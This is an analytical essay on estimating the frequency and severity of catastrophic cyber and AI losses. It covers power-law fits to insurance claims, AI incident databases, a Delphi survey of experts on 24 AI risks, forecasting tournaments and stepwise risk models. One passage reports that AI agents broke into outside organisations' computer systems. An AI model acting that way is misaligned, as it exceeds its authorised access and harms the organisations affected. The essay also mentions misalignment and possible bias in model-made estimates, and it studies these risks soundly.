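Cyber insurers have fewer large losses to study than banks. A recent catalogue lists 24 cyber events in 30 years that each cost at least $800 million, only six of them in the last decade. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) try to make up for this shortage by studying smaller events that hit several organisations at once.

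Researchers used a language model to separate one-off cyber insurance claims from those with a shared cause, using claims from 2020 to 2024. They identified more than 150 events involving over 5,000 claims. When they checked 600 claims by hand, four labels were wrong. Because of deductibles and policy limits, insurance payouts exclude some of the economic loss, so the researchers ranked events by the number of victims and gave more weight to years with fewer claims. All four events in the period that cost more than $1 billion ranked in the top ten, although one was only seventh.

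The fitted tail index is 0.74, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. To test the fit, Henderson and colleagues simulated data sets from the fitted curve and measured how much each differed from its own best-fitting power law. The fit was worse than for the real data in 52% of the simulations, and a power law is usually considered plausible if that share is above 10%. A lognormal and a power law with a gradual cut-off both fitted slightly, but not significantly, better. They kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

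They then extrapolated from the largest event in the data, the 2023 attack on users of the MOVEit file-transfer program, for which they assumed a loss of $2 billion. To measure the uncertainty, they refitted the curve to 10,000 random resamples of the events.

| Size relative to MOVEit | Loss | Average years between events | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 10 | $20 billion | 28 | 40 |
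| 100 | $200 billion | 206 | 621 |
| 1,000 | $2 trillion | 906 | 4,486 |

Interpolating between the rows gives a loss of $100 billion or more about once in 110 years, or once in 206 years if MOVEit cost only $1 billion.

The average number of years between events is a poor guide to expected loss, because it gives most weight to the resamples in which large events are rarest. Expected loss is frequency times severity, so the average frequency is the right one to use. If two equally likely fits give one event in 20 years and one in 392 years, the average gap is 206 years, but the average frequency is 2.6% a year, or one event in 38 years. With a standard deviation three times the mean, the difference could be large.

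Losses larger than $200 billion are possible. Multiplying each loss in the table by its frequency gives about $1 billion a year for the $200 billion event and $2.2 billion a year for the $2 trillion event. The larger event contributes more to expected loss, but the data are less informative about it.

The most important assumption is that one distribution covers both small and large events. No catastrophe in the claims data cost more than about $1.7 billion, so we can't use them to test whether the same curve holds at 100 times that size. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, the older catalogue has nine events since 1998 that were at least ten times as large, while the fitted curve predicts about one. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of the catalogue's losses occurred between 1998 and 2004. That may well explain the gap, but it also means the frequency of large events has changed greatly within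 30 years.

The extrapolation could also be too pessimistic. During the NotPetya attack of 2017, companies that heard about it switched off their computers, which limited the spread. Losses may also grow more slowly than the number of victims. If they grow as the number of victims to the power 0.7, an index of 0.74 for victims becomes 0.74/0.7, or about 1.06, for losses, and the mean is finite. The study makes good use of scarce data, and its figure for $20 billion losses is a reasonable starting point, but its figure for $200 billion losses depends much more on the assumed curve.

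### AI incident databases

Records of AI harm are growing quickly, but frequencies and severities are hard to estimate from them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of incidents reported in the media, had 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses the same reports and adds severity ratings, had 1,498 incidents in June 2026. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) searched hundreds of millions of news articles and kept 54,386.

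Part of the difference comes from how researchers decide that two reports describe the same incident. Zhang and colleagues grouped 264,776 reports of specific events, adding a report to a group only if it matched every report already there. When they tried a looser rule, more than 260,000 reports ended up in a single group. But the strict rule can split one incident into several groups. In a test on 351 known incidents, it produced 476 groups.

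Under the strict rule, 30% of incidents have a single report, and the most-reported incident has 151. The number of reports per incident approximately follows a power law in the tail, with an exponent of about 2.53. Report counts measure publicity, so this exponent does not describe harm. A fake video of a celebrity could attract 100 reports, while a faulty benefits system that cuts off thousands of families could attract one.

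#### How severe the incidents are

Severity ratings are closer to the information needed to rank risks. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the MIT tracker, which rates every incident from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents (78%) were rated 1, and only 10 (0.7%) were rated 5.

A rating of 1 for a kind of harm seems to include cases where that harm barely applies. One incident that harmed airline passengers and crew has a 4 for physical harm but a 1 for malicious content and for privacy. The ratings therefore don't show that 78% of incidents caused a small financial loss. They also give only an order, like the scores in a risk matrix, so nobody can estimate α from them.

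Giudici and colleagues calculate how concentrated the ratings are in each category. Concentration is high when nearly all of a category's incidents share one rating, even if it is the lowest. They find the highest concentration for environmental and infrastructure harm, and suggest that such categories may deserve closer attention. They also calculate a separate score that rises as direct harms become more severe. One of their two main concentration measures ranks the ten categories in exactly the opposite order to this score, with environmental harm first by concentration and last by severity. They warn that high concentration does not imply greater severity, which is important for anyone setting priorities.

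#### How often they happen

An analyst can turn a count of incidents into a frequency only by knowing how much people use the systems and what share of harms gets reported. If reports double while use triples, and the share of harms reported stays the same, the risk per use has fallen by a third. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incident databases can't measure risk without this information.

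California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions, and there are official figures for the miles the cars drive. Most AI systems have no similar records. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate use from the number of people who had bookmarked the main software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

### From agent break-ins to catastrophes

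In 2026, AI developers disclosed cases in which their agents had entered outside organisations' computer systems. These cases show that such events are possible, and counting them gives a rough frequency for small ones. Estimating the frequency of large ones requires the same extrapolation as in the cyber study, but from much less data.

Suppose five such break-ins happen in a year, each costing at least $1 million. If losses follow a power law with α = 0.74, a loss above $10 billion should occur about once in 180 years. If α is 1.5, it should occur once in 200,000 years. Five events are too few to tell which value is right. Even the frequency is uncertain, since five events are consistent with a true average of anywhere from about 1.6 to 11.7 a year.

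Small and large events may not belong on the same curve. Staff can notice and stop an agent that breaks into a company's server during a test. For the same behaviour to cause mass deaths, the agent would probably need further abilities, and several separate defences would have to fail. Break-ins provide evidence about the early steps towards such a disaster but very little about the later ones. Developers also change their systems after each incident, so this year's incident rate may not apply to next year's agents.

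#### The limit from an empty record

A record without any catastrophes still contains some information. If catastrophes occur at random at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn). Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the rate:

λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After ten years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is 0.3 a year, and after 100 years it is 0.03. Lowering it to one in 1,000 a year would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe. The superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is about 0.005% a year, and showing that the true rate was no higher would take about 60,000 uneventful years. A short record therefore gives almost no support to either side in the argument about AI catastrophe.

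The record is compatible with any expected loss between zero and 2.4 billion lives a year. The low end uses the observed frequency of zero. The high end multiplies the upper limit of 0.3 a year by the world's population, and the result is absurd, so the limit should not be treated as an estimate of the frequency.

The same reasoning applies to incidents instead of years. If 20 agent break-ins have all ended without a catastrophe, the share that would end in one could still be as high as 14%. This assumes that the 20 cases are independent and that future ones will resemble them. Running a thousand copies of the same model for a year does not provide 1,000 independent years of experience, because the copies share the same flaws.

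The formula also requires conditions to stay constant, which is a poor assumption for a technology that changes every few months. Suppose the rate of catastrophe doubles each year as systems become more capable. If this year's rate is r, last year's was r/2, the year before's was r/4, and so on, so the expected number of catastrophes over the whole record is at most 2r, however long the record is. The upper limit on r is then 1.5 catastrophes per year, whether the record covers ten years without a catastrophe or 100.

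## Expert estimates in place of frequencies

To rank catastrophes that have no usable record, an organisation can ask specialists to estimate probabilities through a structured procedure called expert elicitation. Saeri and colleagues did this for 24 AI risks at once in a Delphi study, which makes it a good test of how detailed a ranking such estimates can support.

### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and published the results in June 2026. Of these experts, 214 completed every round. The survey covered 24 risks, ranging from toxic content and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts judged severity only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

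For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they judged each level to be over the next five years. "Negligible" meant a financial loss below $10,000, "minor" up to $1 million, "substantial" up to $100 million and "severe" up to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" covered losses from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion, more than a million deaths, and harms with no price, such as a global collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several kinds of harm.

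In the later rounds, experts saw the group's answers and anonymous reasons, and could change their own. They rated each risk under two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumed no additional measures against AI risks, while "pragmatic mitigations" assumed that governments and organisations would make cost-effective efforts. These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual, with negligible harm counted as 1 and catastrophic harm as 5:

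| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to get ahead.

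The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, they put five above 10% and all 24 above 5%. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of what the experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. They also warn that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks above or below 10%.

### Why the order is fragile

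Three risks tie for first place on mean severity, but their chances of catastrophe differ by up to five percentage points. The tie is possible because mean severity averages the level numbers rather than the losses. An expert who puts 50 points on "substantial" and 50 on "severe" gives a mean severity of 3.5, as does one who puts 37.5 on "negligible" and 62.5 on "catastrophic". The first expert's answers imply an expected loss of at most about $5 billion, and the second's imply at least $62.5 billion.

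Ranking the risks by chance of catastrophe rather than mean severity changes the top five. AI misalignment, in which systems act against human goals, had about a 17% chance of catastrophe, and governance failure had about 14%. Both chances are higher than that of false information, which made the top five by mean severity. MIT's *Severity Rankings*, an interactive page of the results, lets readers sort the risks by either measure.

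Sampling error is large compared with most of the gaps. If the averages for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics are independent, the intervals in the table imply that the 4.9-point gap between them has a margin of error of nearly 7 points. The 8.7-point gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is more likely to be real. This test is rough because some experts rated both risks in a pair.

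Differences between the panels could affect the ranking as much as chance does. Of the 272 experts, 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities, 68 in competitive dynamics and 34 in environmental harm. If people who study dangerous capabilities tend to be more worried about AI in general, that risk will rank higher than it should. Asking every expert about every risk would remove this problem, but many would be guessing about subjects they don't know.

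The choice of scenario also changes how the risks rank. With pragmatic mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics drops to 7%, below environmental harm at 12% and inequality and unemployment at 11%. Experts may have thought that races between developers are easier to control than data centres' energy use. But Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the mitigations short to avoid steering the answers, so different experts may have imagined different policies.

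#### Unequal losses in the top category

The most serious difficulty for a ranking by expected loss also affects the top band of a risk matrix, where losses of $100 billion and $10 trillion get the same score. The table below shows what different average losses would imply over the five years, assuming for simplicity that every catastrophe is a financial loss.

| Average catastrophe, dangerous capabilities | Average catastrophe, competitive dynamics | Expected loss, dangerous capabilities | Expected loss, competitive dynamics |
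|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $215 billion | $166 billion |
| $500 billion | $1 trillion | $108 billion | $166 billion |
| $100 billion | $10 trillion | $22 billion | $1,660 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $2,150 billion | $17 billion |

Competitive dynamics ranks first whenever its catastrophes cost on average more than about 1.3 times as much as those from dangerous capabilities. Together, the lower levels add at most about $8 billion to either risk, which is too little to restore the order in the second and third rows.

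A difference in the tail index α alone can reverse the ranking. Suppose losses above $100 billion follow a power law capped at $100 trillion, with α at 1.5 for dangerous capabilities and 1.1 for competitive dynamics. The expected losses are then about $62 billion and $91 billion, respectively. The experts' answers give no basis for choosing α for either risk, because the experts never had to say how bad a catastrophe would be.

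The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. In a pilot, testers thought $10 billion was too low a threshold for catastrophe, partly because some harms already cost more than that each year. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the upper limit of "severe" at $10 billion.

### Adding the risks together

If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of catastrophe and are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

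1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85, or 85%

Saeri and colleagues reject this inference. They did not ask for the joint probability, and they expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated. If the same few events accounted for all the catastrophes, the chance of at least one could be as low as 21.5%, the highest estimate for any single risk.

Expected losses can be added even when risks are correlated, but not when the same loss is counted under more than one risk. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics also overlaps with other risks, but as a cause of them. A race does most of its harm by leading developers to release unsafe systems, and the resulting damage may also be counted under misalignment or cyberattacks. Ranking competitive dynamics against those risks makes little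 sense, because slowing the race would reduce them too.

### What experts worry about most

Every expert was also asked to choose, from all 24 risks, the three that concerned them most over the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%). Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 8th by this measure but 20th by severity.

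Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may be especially noticeable, or that experts care about things the severity scale leaves out. Experts may also have been thinking about frequency. Overreliance could affect many people without any single incident being severe, and the severity question asked for the likelihood of each level of harm, not how often it would occur. An organisation using the concern ranking would give overreliance a higher priority than one using the severity ranking, and the experts' answers alone are not enough to determine which ranking is closer to expected loss.

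### Forecasting tournaments

A forecasting tournament pays people for accurate forecasts, which the organizers later check where they can. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. According to FRI's overview of the AI results, the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, the accurate generalists mentioned earlier.

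*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Experts and superforecasters first made forecasts alone and then discussed them with others of their own type. Organisers then merged expert groups with superforecaster groups, and the merged groups debated again before submitting new forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the task.

Nobody can wait until 2100 to pay for an accurate forecast. FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that the tournament therefore tested bonuses for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. It gives these median estimates for all causes combined:

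| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The groups disagreed most about AI. Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament's estimate of extinction risk from AI as roughly 3%, nearly eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months, discussion had not materially changed either group's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

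#### Comparing tournaments with the Delphi study

The tournament's estimates are far lower than the Delphi study's, but the tournament defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, 800 times the Delphi threshold. Saeri and colleagues put comparable tournament estimates of catastrophe at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

A power law shows how much of the gap this could explain. If the chance of more than a million deaths is 21.5%, the chance of more than 800 million is 21.5% × 800^−α, which is 0.35% if α is about 0.6 and 0.01% if α is about 1.15. Both values of α are close to tail indices measured for other hazards, so the two sets of estimates don't necessarily conflict. They don't confirm each other either, because α could be anywhere in this range. Where α is 1 or less, the mean loss is infinite unless losses are capped. The comparison is also loose because the Delphi study's definition of a catastrophe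 doesn't require any deaths.

The Delphi study reports averages, while the tournament's headline figures are medians. If five forecasters answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 50%, the median is 1% and the average is 11.3%. The average is the natural choice for calculating expected loss if all five forecasters deserve equal trust, but one very high estimate can account for most of it.

The average estimate also depends on which experts are surveyed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about AI safety may make people more concerned, but people who are already concerned may also be more likely to study it. If the experts on a panel who are familiar with AI safety give 25% and the rest give 5%, raising the share of familiar experts from 40% to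 60% raises the average from 13% to 17%. That change is nearly as large as the gap between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics.

Recruitment and dropout can shift a panel's estimates in the same direction. Saeri and colleagues say people who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may be more concerned than other experts. In the tournament, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, according to figures a reader quoted in a comment on FRI's announcement.

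### Whether accurate forecasters can settle the disagreement

The groups' forecasting records give little reason to trust one over the other. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examines the first 38 of 172 questions with known answers. Experts answering questions in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate.

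Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. For gold-medal performance at the Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. Both groups also overestimated progress in some climate technologies, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general.

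These results are a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' scepticism about how fast AI will improve. They are weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe, which also depends on how people use AI systems and whether safeguards work. FRI found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and another that extended the current trend. FRI says this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. An algorithm that always predicts no change will do well on such questions, but it would assign a catastrophe zero probability until one occurred.

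#### Scoring rare events

Very small probabilities are hard to test, even in a perfectly run tournament. Accuracy is often measured by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't (*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, 2024). A perfect forecast scores 0, a 50% forecast scores 0.25, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1.

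Suppose two forecasters estimate the probabilities of 100 independent events that each have a 1% chance of happening. One gives the correct 1% every time and the other gives 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the second forecaster gets the better total score despite being wrong by a factor of ten. For catastrophic AI risk, we don't have even 100 independent tests, and one catastrophe might prevent any more.

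#### How the question changes the answer

*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reviews research showing that people tend to overestimate the chance of rare events and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. This is partly because an estimate near zero can be too high by much more than it can be too low. If nine experts correctly say 0.1% and the tenth says 10%, the average is about 1.1%, or eleven times the true probability. Combining more answers does not necessarily remove the bias.

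The opposite error also occurs. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the tournament's future, FRI notes that people usually ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight when asked about them. Surveys on catastrophe cover such events, so the resulting estimates may be too high.

The format of a question can greatly affect the estimates people give. Readers of FRI's announcement discuss a survey of the public in which people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave extinction estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who used percentages. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team but was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, who were more used to the subject or to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect half as large in orders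 of magnitude would still change an estimate a thousandfold.

The Delphi study's five levels could cause a similar problem. An expert with no idea what to expect might put 20 points on each level, which is close to the average the panel gave catastrophe for its two most dangerous risks. If the scale had split catastrophe into two levels, for losses above and below $1 trillion, an even spread over the six levels would have given catastrophe 33 points in total. The number of levels may have influenced the panel's answers, although they weren't simply an even spread, which would have produced a mean severity of 3 rather than 3.49.

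### When the reasoning behind an estimate may be wrong

Some estimates come from a technical argument instead of a vote, and these can be extremely small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such an estimate is only the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Write r for the probability given in a safety report, f for the chance that the report's argument is flawed and d for the chance of catastrophe if it is. Allowing for error, the total risk is

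r × (1 − f) + d × f

The report provides only r. When that number is tiny, the second half of the formula can be much larger than the first.

Ord and colleagues' main examples are particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, physicists considered whether it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same form. One influential analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. Its argument has about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

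How much this matters depends on d, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. If d is one in 1,000, the total risk is about 3 in a million a year, some 1,500 times the published limit. If d is one in a million, the total is only about 5 in a billion a year. Ord and colleagues admit that d is usually the hardest number to estimate, so their formula is more useful for showing that an estimate is overconfident than for producing a new one.

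The analysis turned out to be flawed because it treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, without accounting for the fact that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Other researchers pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit on the risk was below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original, which shows that a flaw in an argument for safety doesn't mean the danger is real.

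Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty can raise a near-zero estimate much more than it can lower it, because the estimate has almost no room to fall. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example, a physicist's spoken estimate that the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva was less than 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify a total probability that small without strong independent evidence.

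The quality of an argument can therefore matter more to a ranking than the estimate it produces. Suppose one developer reports a one-in-100-million chance of catastrophe, based on a new kind of argument with a 5% chance of being flawed. Another reports a one-in-a-million chance, based on an argument with a 0.1% chance of being flawed. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000 when either argument is flawed, the total risk is about 50 in a million for the first developer and 2 in a million for the second, even though the first reported the lower risk.

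Independent arguments can reduce the problem. If three arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. Three AI evaluations by the same team using the same tests would provide much less protection.

The effect is different for moderate probabilities. Ord and colleagues say that allowing for error might change an estimate of 10% only to 10.001%, but this assumes that the argument is very likely to be sound, and nobody can be that confident in a five-year forecast about AI. With a 40% chance that the reasoning behind the Delphi study's 21.5% is wrong, the total would be 12.9% if the risk in that case were zero, or 32.9% if it were 50%. Allowing for model error can therefore raise or lower the Delphi estimates, so it is no reason to treat them as too low.

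### An order or broad groups

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that decision-makers should not ignore elicited numbers altogether. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in 1986 despite warnings from engineers, who had no large statistical trials to rely on either. When doing nothing is itself a choice, people have to work with imprecise expert estimates. This is a good argument for taking the risks seriously, but it doesn't require believing an exact ranking.

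The Delphi results support sorting the risks into broad groups by chance of catastrophe, at least as a description of what this panel believed in late 2025. Dangerous capabilities and weapons, both above 20%, belong in a higher group than the six risks below 10%. The results don't support ranking the top five against each other, though there is some evidence that false information belongs below dangerous capabilities.

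The expert estimates are not enough to rank the risks by expected loss, or even to sort them into broad groups. The estimated chance of catastrophe is above 5% for every risk and about 20% for the highest, so these chances differ by at most a factor of about four. Losses within the catastrophic level can differ by a factor of 100 or more. A risk near the bottom of the list could therefore have the largest expected loss if its catastrophes were much worse than those of the other risks.

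In a future study, researchers could improve on this by asking experts to divide their catastrophe points among further levels, such as $100 billion to $1 trillion, $1 trillion to $10 trillion, and more than $10 trillion. They could also ask which events each expert has in mind, so that analysts could remove losses that appear under several risks. The highest level would still have no upper limit, and experts would disagree about it most, but analysts could use their answers to check whether the ranking depends on that level.

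## Scenario and causal models of AI harm

An expert answering a survey question about the chance of catastrophe has to judge everything at once, including who might cause it, which safeguards might fail and how bad the result would be. Engineers in other industries break a disaster that has never happened into steps, estimate each one and combine the results. For example, nobody has seen an AI-assisted attack shut down a national power grid, but security specialists know something about how often attackers get into a utility's office network and how often they reach the control systems from there.

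### Estimating a disaster in steps

The nuclear industry was the first to do this on a large scale, in the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* explains that the study combined fault trees with event trees. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from one failure, such as a loss of coolant, and traces what happens next depending on whether each safety system works.

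If a disaster requires every step in a sequence, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If either of two independent routes is enough, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting into a company's network by tricking an employee and a 20% chance through a software flaw. The chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. If the attacker then has a 10% chance of reaching the control systems, the chance of completing the attack is 4.4%.

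Each of these numbers is easier to estimate than the final one, but errors multiply along with the probabilities. Ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time give a 35% chance of overall success, while ten steps at 80% give 11%. An analyst can also miss a route, which may be one reason engineering models understated the frequency of nuclear losses above $1 billion by a factor of about 100.

### SaferAI's method

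In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published a way to do this for AI. In the version for deliberate misuse, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply four factors for each scenario:

expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

This is the frequency-times-severity rule with frequency split into three parts.

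The analysts first choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack, which gives 560 combinations in their cyber example. They keep those that are plausible, have happened before or could benefit most from AI. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this favours familiar attacks, but consider that acceptable for a forecast of the next 12 months. It is a bigger drawback for ranking catastrophes, because the worst ones may be unfamiliar.

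The analysts next estimate a baseline for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. They base it on past attack rates, incident reports and case studies, and a specialist reviews it. To test the review, they secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one specialist, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one specialist and three changed probabilities.

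The number of actors is estimated separately from the number of attempts because AI could affect the two differently. It might attract people who could not have carried out an attack before, and might let existing groups work faster.

The analysts model the chance of success in the most detail. They split an attack into necessary steps until a specialist can estimate the probability of each one, assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. Splitting too finely can make the estimate worse. A specialist who judges whether a government's hackers could break into a network can draw on how often they have done so, whereas a list of specific routes will leave some out. The method has no allowance for missing routes, although Bayesian models often include one.

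Specialists estimate damage, like the other factors, by giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two.

To estimate the change due to AI, the specialists consider a hypothetical system and the hardest task it can solve in a standard test, then estimate what each factor would be if attackers had that system. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. They answer alone, then discuss and revise their answers. The analysts can later use a new AI model's test score to find the corresponding risk without another survey.

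The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which combines uncertain numbers by drawing them at random many times. Each run picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from curves fitted to that expert's answers, and multiplies the values. The results show how uncertain the experts are about the average annual harm, not how much harm varies from year to year. A 5% chance that the expected harm exceeds $1 billion therefore doesn't mean a 5% chance of losing more than $1 billion next year.

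The method doesn't explicitly model the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although an easier attack should attract more people. Suppose AI turns out to be either a weak aid, with 10 attackers who each have a 10% chance of success, or a strong one, with 100 attackers who each have a 50% chance. If the two cases are equally likely and each attacker tries once, the expected number of successes is 25.5. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance of success gives only 16.5.

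### Nine models of cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They measure AI ability with Cybench, which has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities.

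Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. A full set of answers for that scenario would require 50 estimates from each expert, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the experts with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

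In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in October 2025 raised expected harm above the baseline. The largest relative increase was for amateur phishing. AI that could solve every task considered from the two tests would raise the estimates further. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and an attacker's skill had no clear relation to how much AI helped.

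In the two exceptions, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the models implied that AI lowered expected harm. This was partly because the language model thought that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers. The other reason is more relevant to extreme losses. For quantities such as damage, the simulation uses a curve with a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b, and its mean is

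(a + 4m + b)/6

Suppose the baseline estimate of damage ranges from $1 million to $21 million, with a most likely value of $2 million. The mean is $5 million. If the language model raises the most likely value to $3 million but narrows the range to between $2 million and $4 million, the mean drops to $3 million. Murray and colleagues report that the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Part of the apparent fall in risk therefore came from losing the high end of the range.

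In the scenario with both human and language-model estimates, the probabilities differed by less than 6% on average. The model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower than the human ones, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. The human estimates also became more heavy-tailed as the hypothetical AI became more capable, but the model's did not. We can't tell which estimates are closer to the truth, but they differed more on the quantities that determine how large a loss could be than on probabilities, which can't exceed 100%.

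Some participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also had doubts about using language models as experts. One concern is circularity, because the estimator is the same kind of system as the one it assesses, and a more capable model might bias its answers.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but think the results can help with relative comparisons, such as prioritising risks. Whether the results can support such comparisons depends mainly on the damage factor.

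### A heavy tail in damage per attack

Murray and colleagues say that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, with rare catastrophes contributing much of the expected harm. They recommend modelling that tail separately instead of relying on experts to allow for it when estimating an average. In their methodology paper, they add that the present approach probably underestimates total risk when tails are fat.

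An example with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose 100 ransomware groups each attack 50 small companies a year, succeed 10% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success. The expected loss is $500 million a year. Five other groups each try to sabotage large infrastructure twice a year and succeed 5% of the time, or once every two years on average across all five groups.

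Experts have to estimate the average damage from a successful sabotage attack. If damage follows a power law that starts at $100 million and has an α of 1.1, a typical record of 100 attacks would average about $500 million, and an expert who knew that record well could reasonably give that figure as a best guess. If the fitted curve runs from $200 million to $900 million and peaks at $500 million, its mean is $517 million. Sabotage then has an expected loss of $258 million a year and ranks below ransomware. The table compares this result with power laws capped at $1 trillion.

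| Model of sabotage damage | Average damage per success | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve, $200–900 million | $517 million | $258 million |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | $297 million | $149 million |
| Power law, α = 1.1 | $662 million | $331 million |
| Power law, α = 0.9 | $1.36 billion | $680 million |
| Power law, α = 0.7 | $3.47 billion | $1.74 billion |

Sabotage ranks first when α is below about 0.98, although the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the chance of success are the same in every row. Without the cap, an α of 1.1 is enough to put it first, because its expected loss is then $550 million. Running the simulation for longer would not reveal the problem, because the fitted curve can never produce an average above $900 million.

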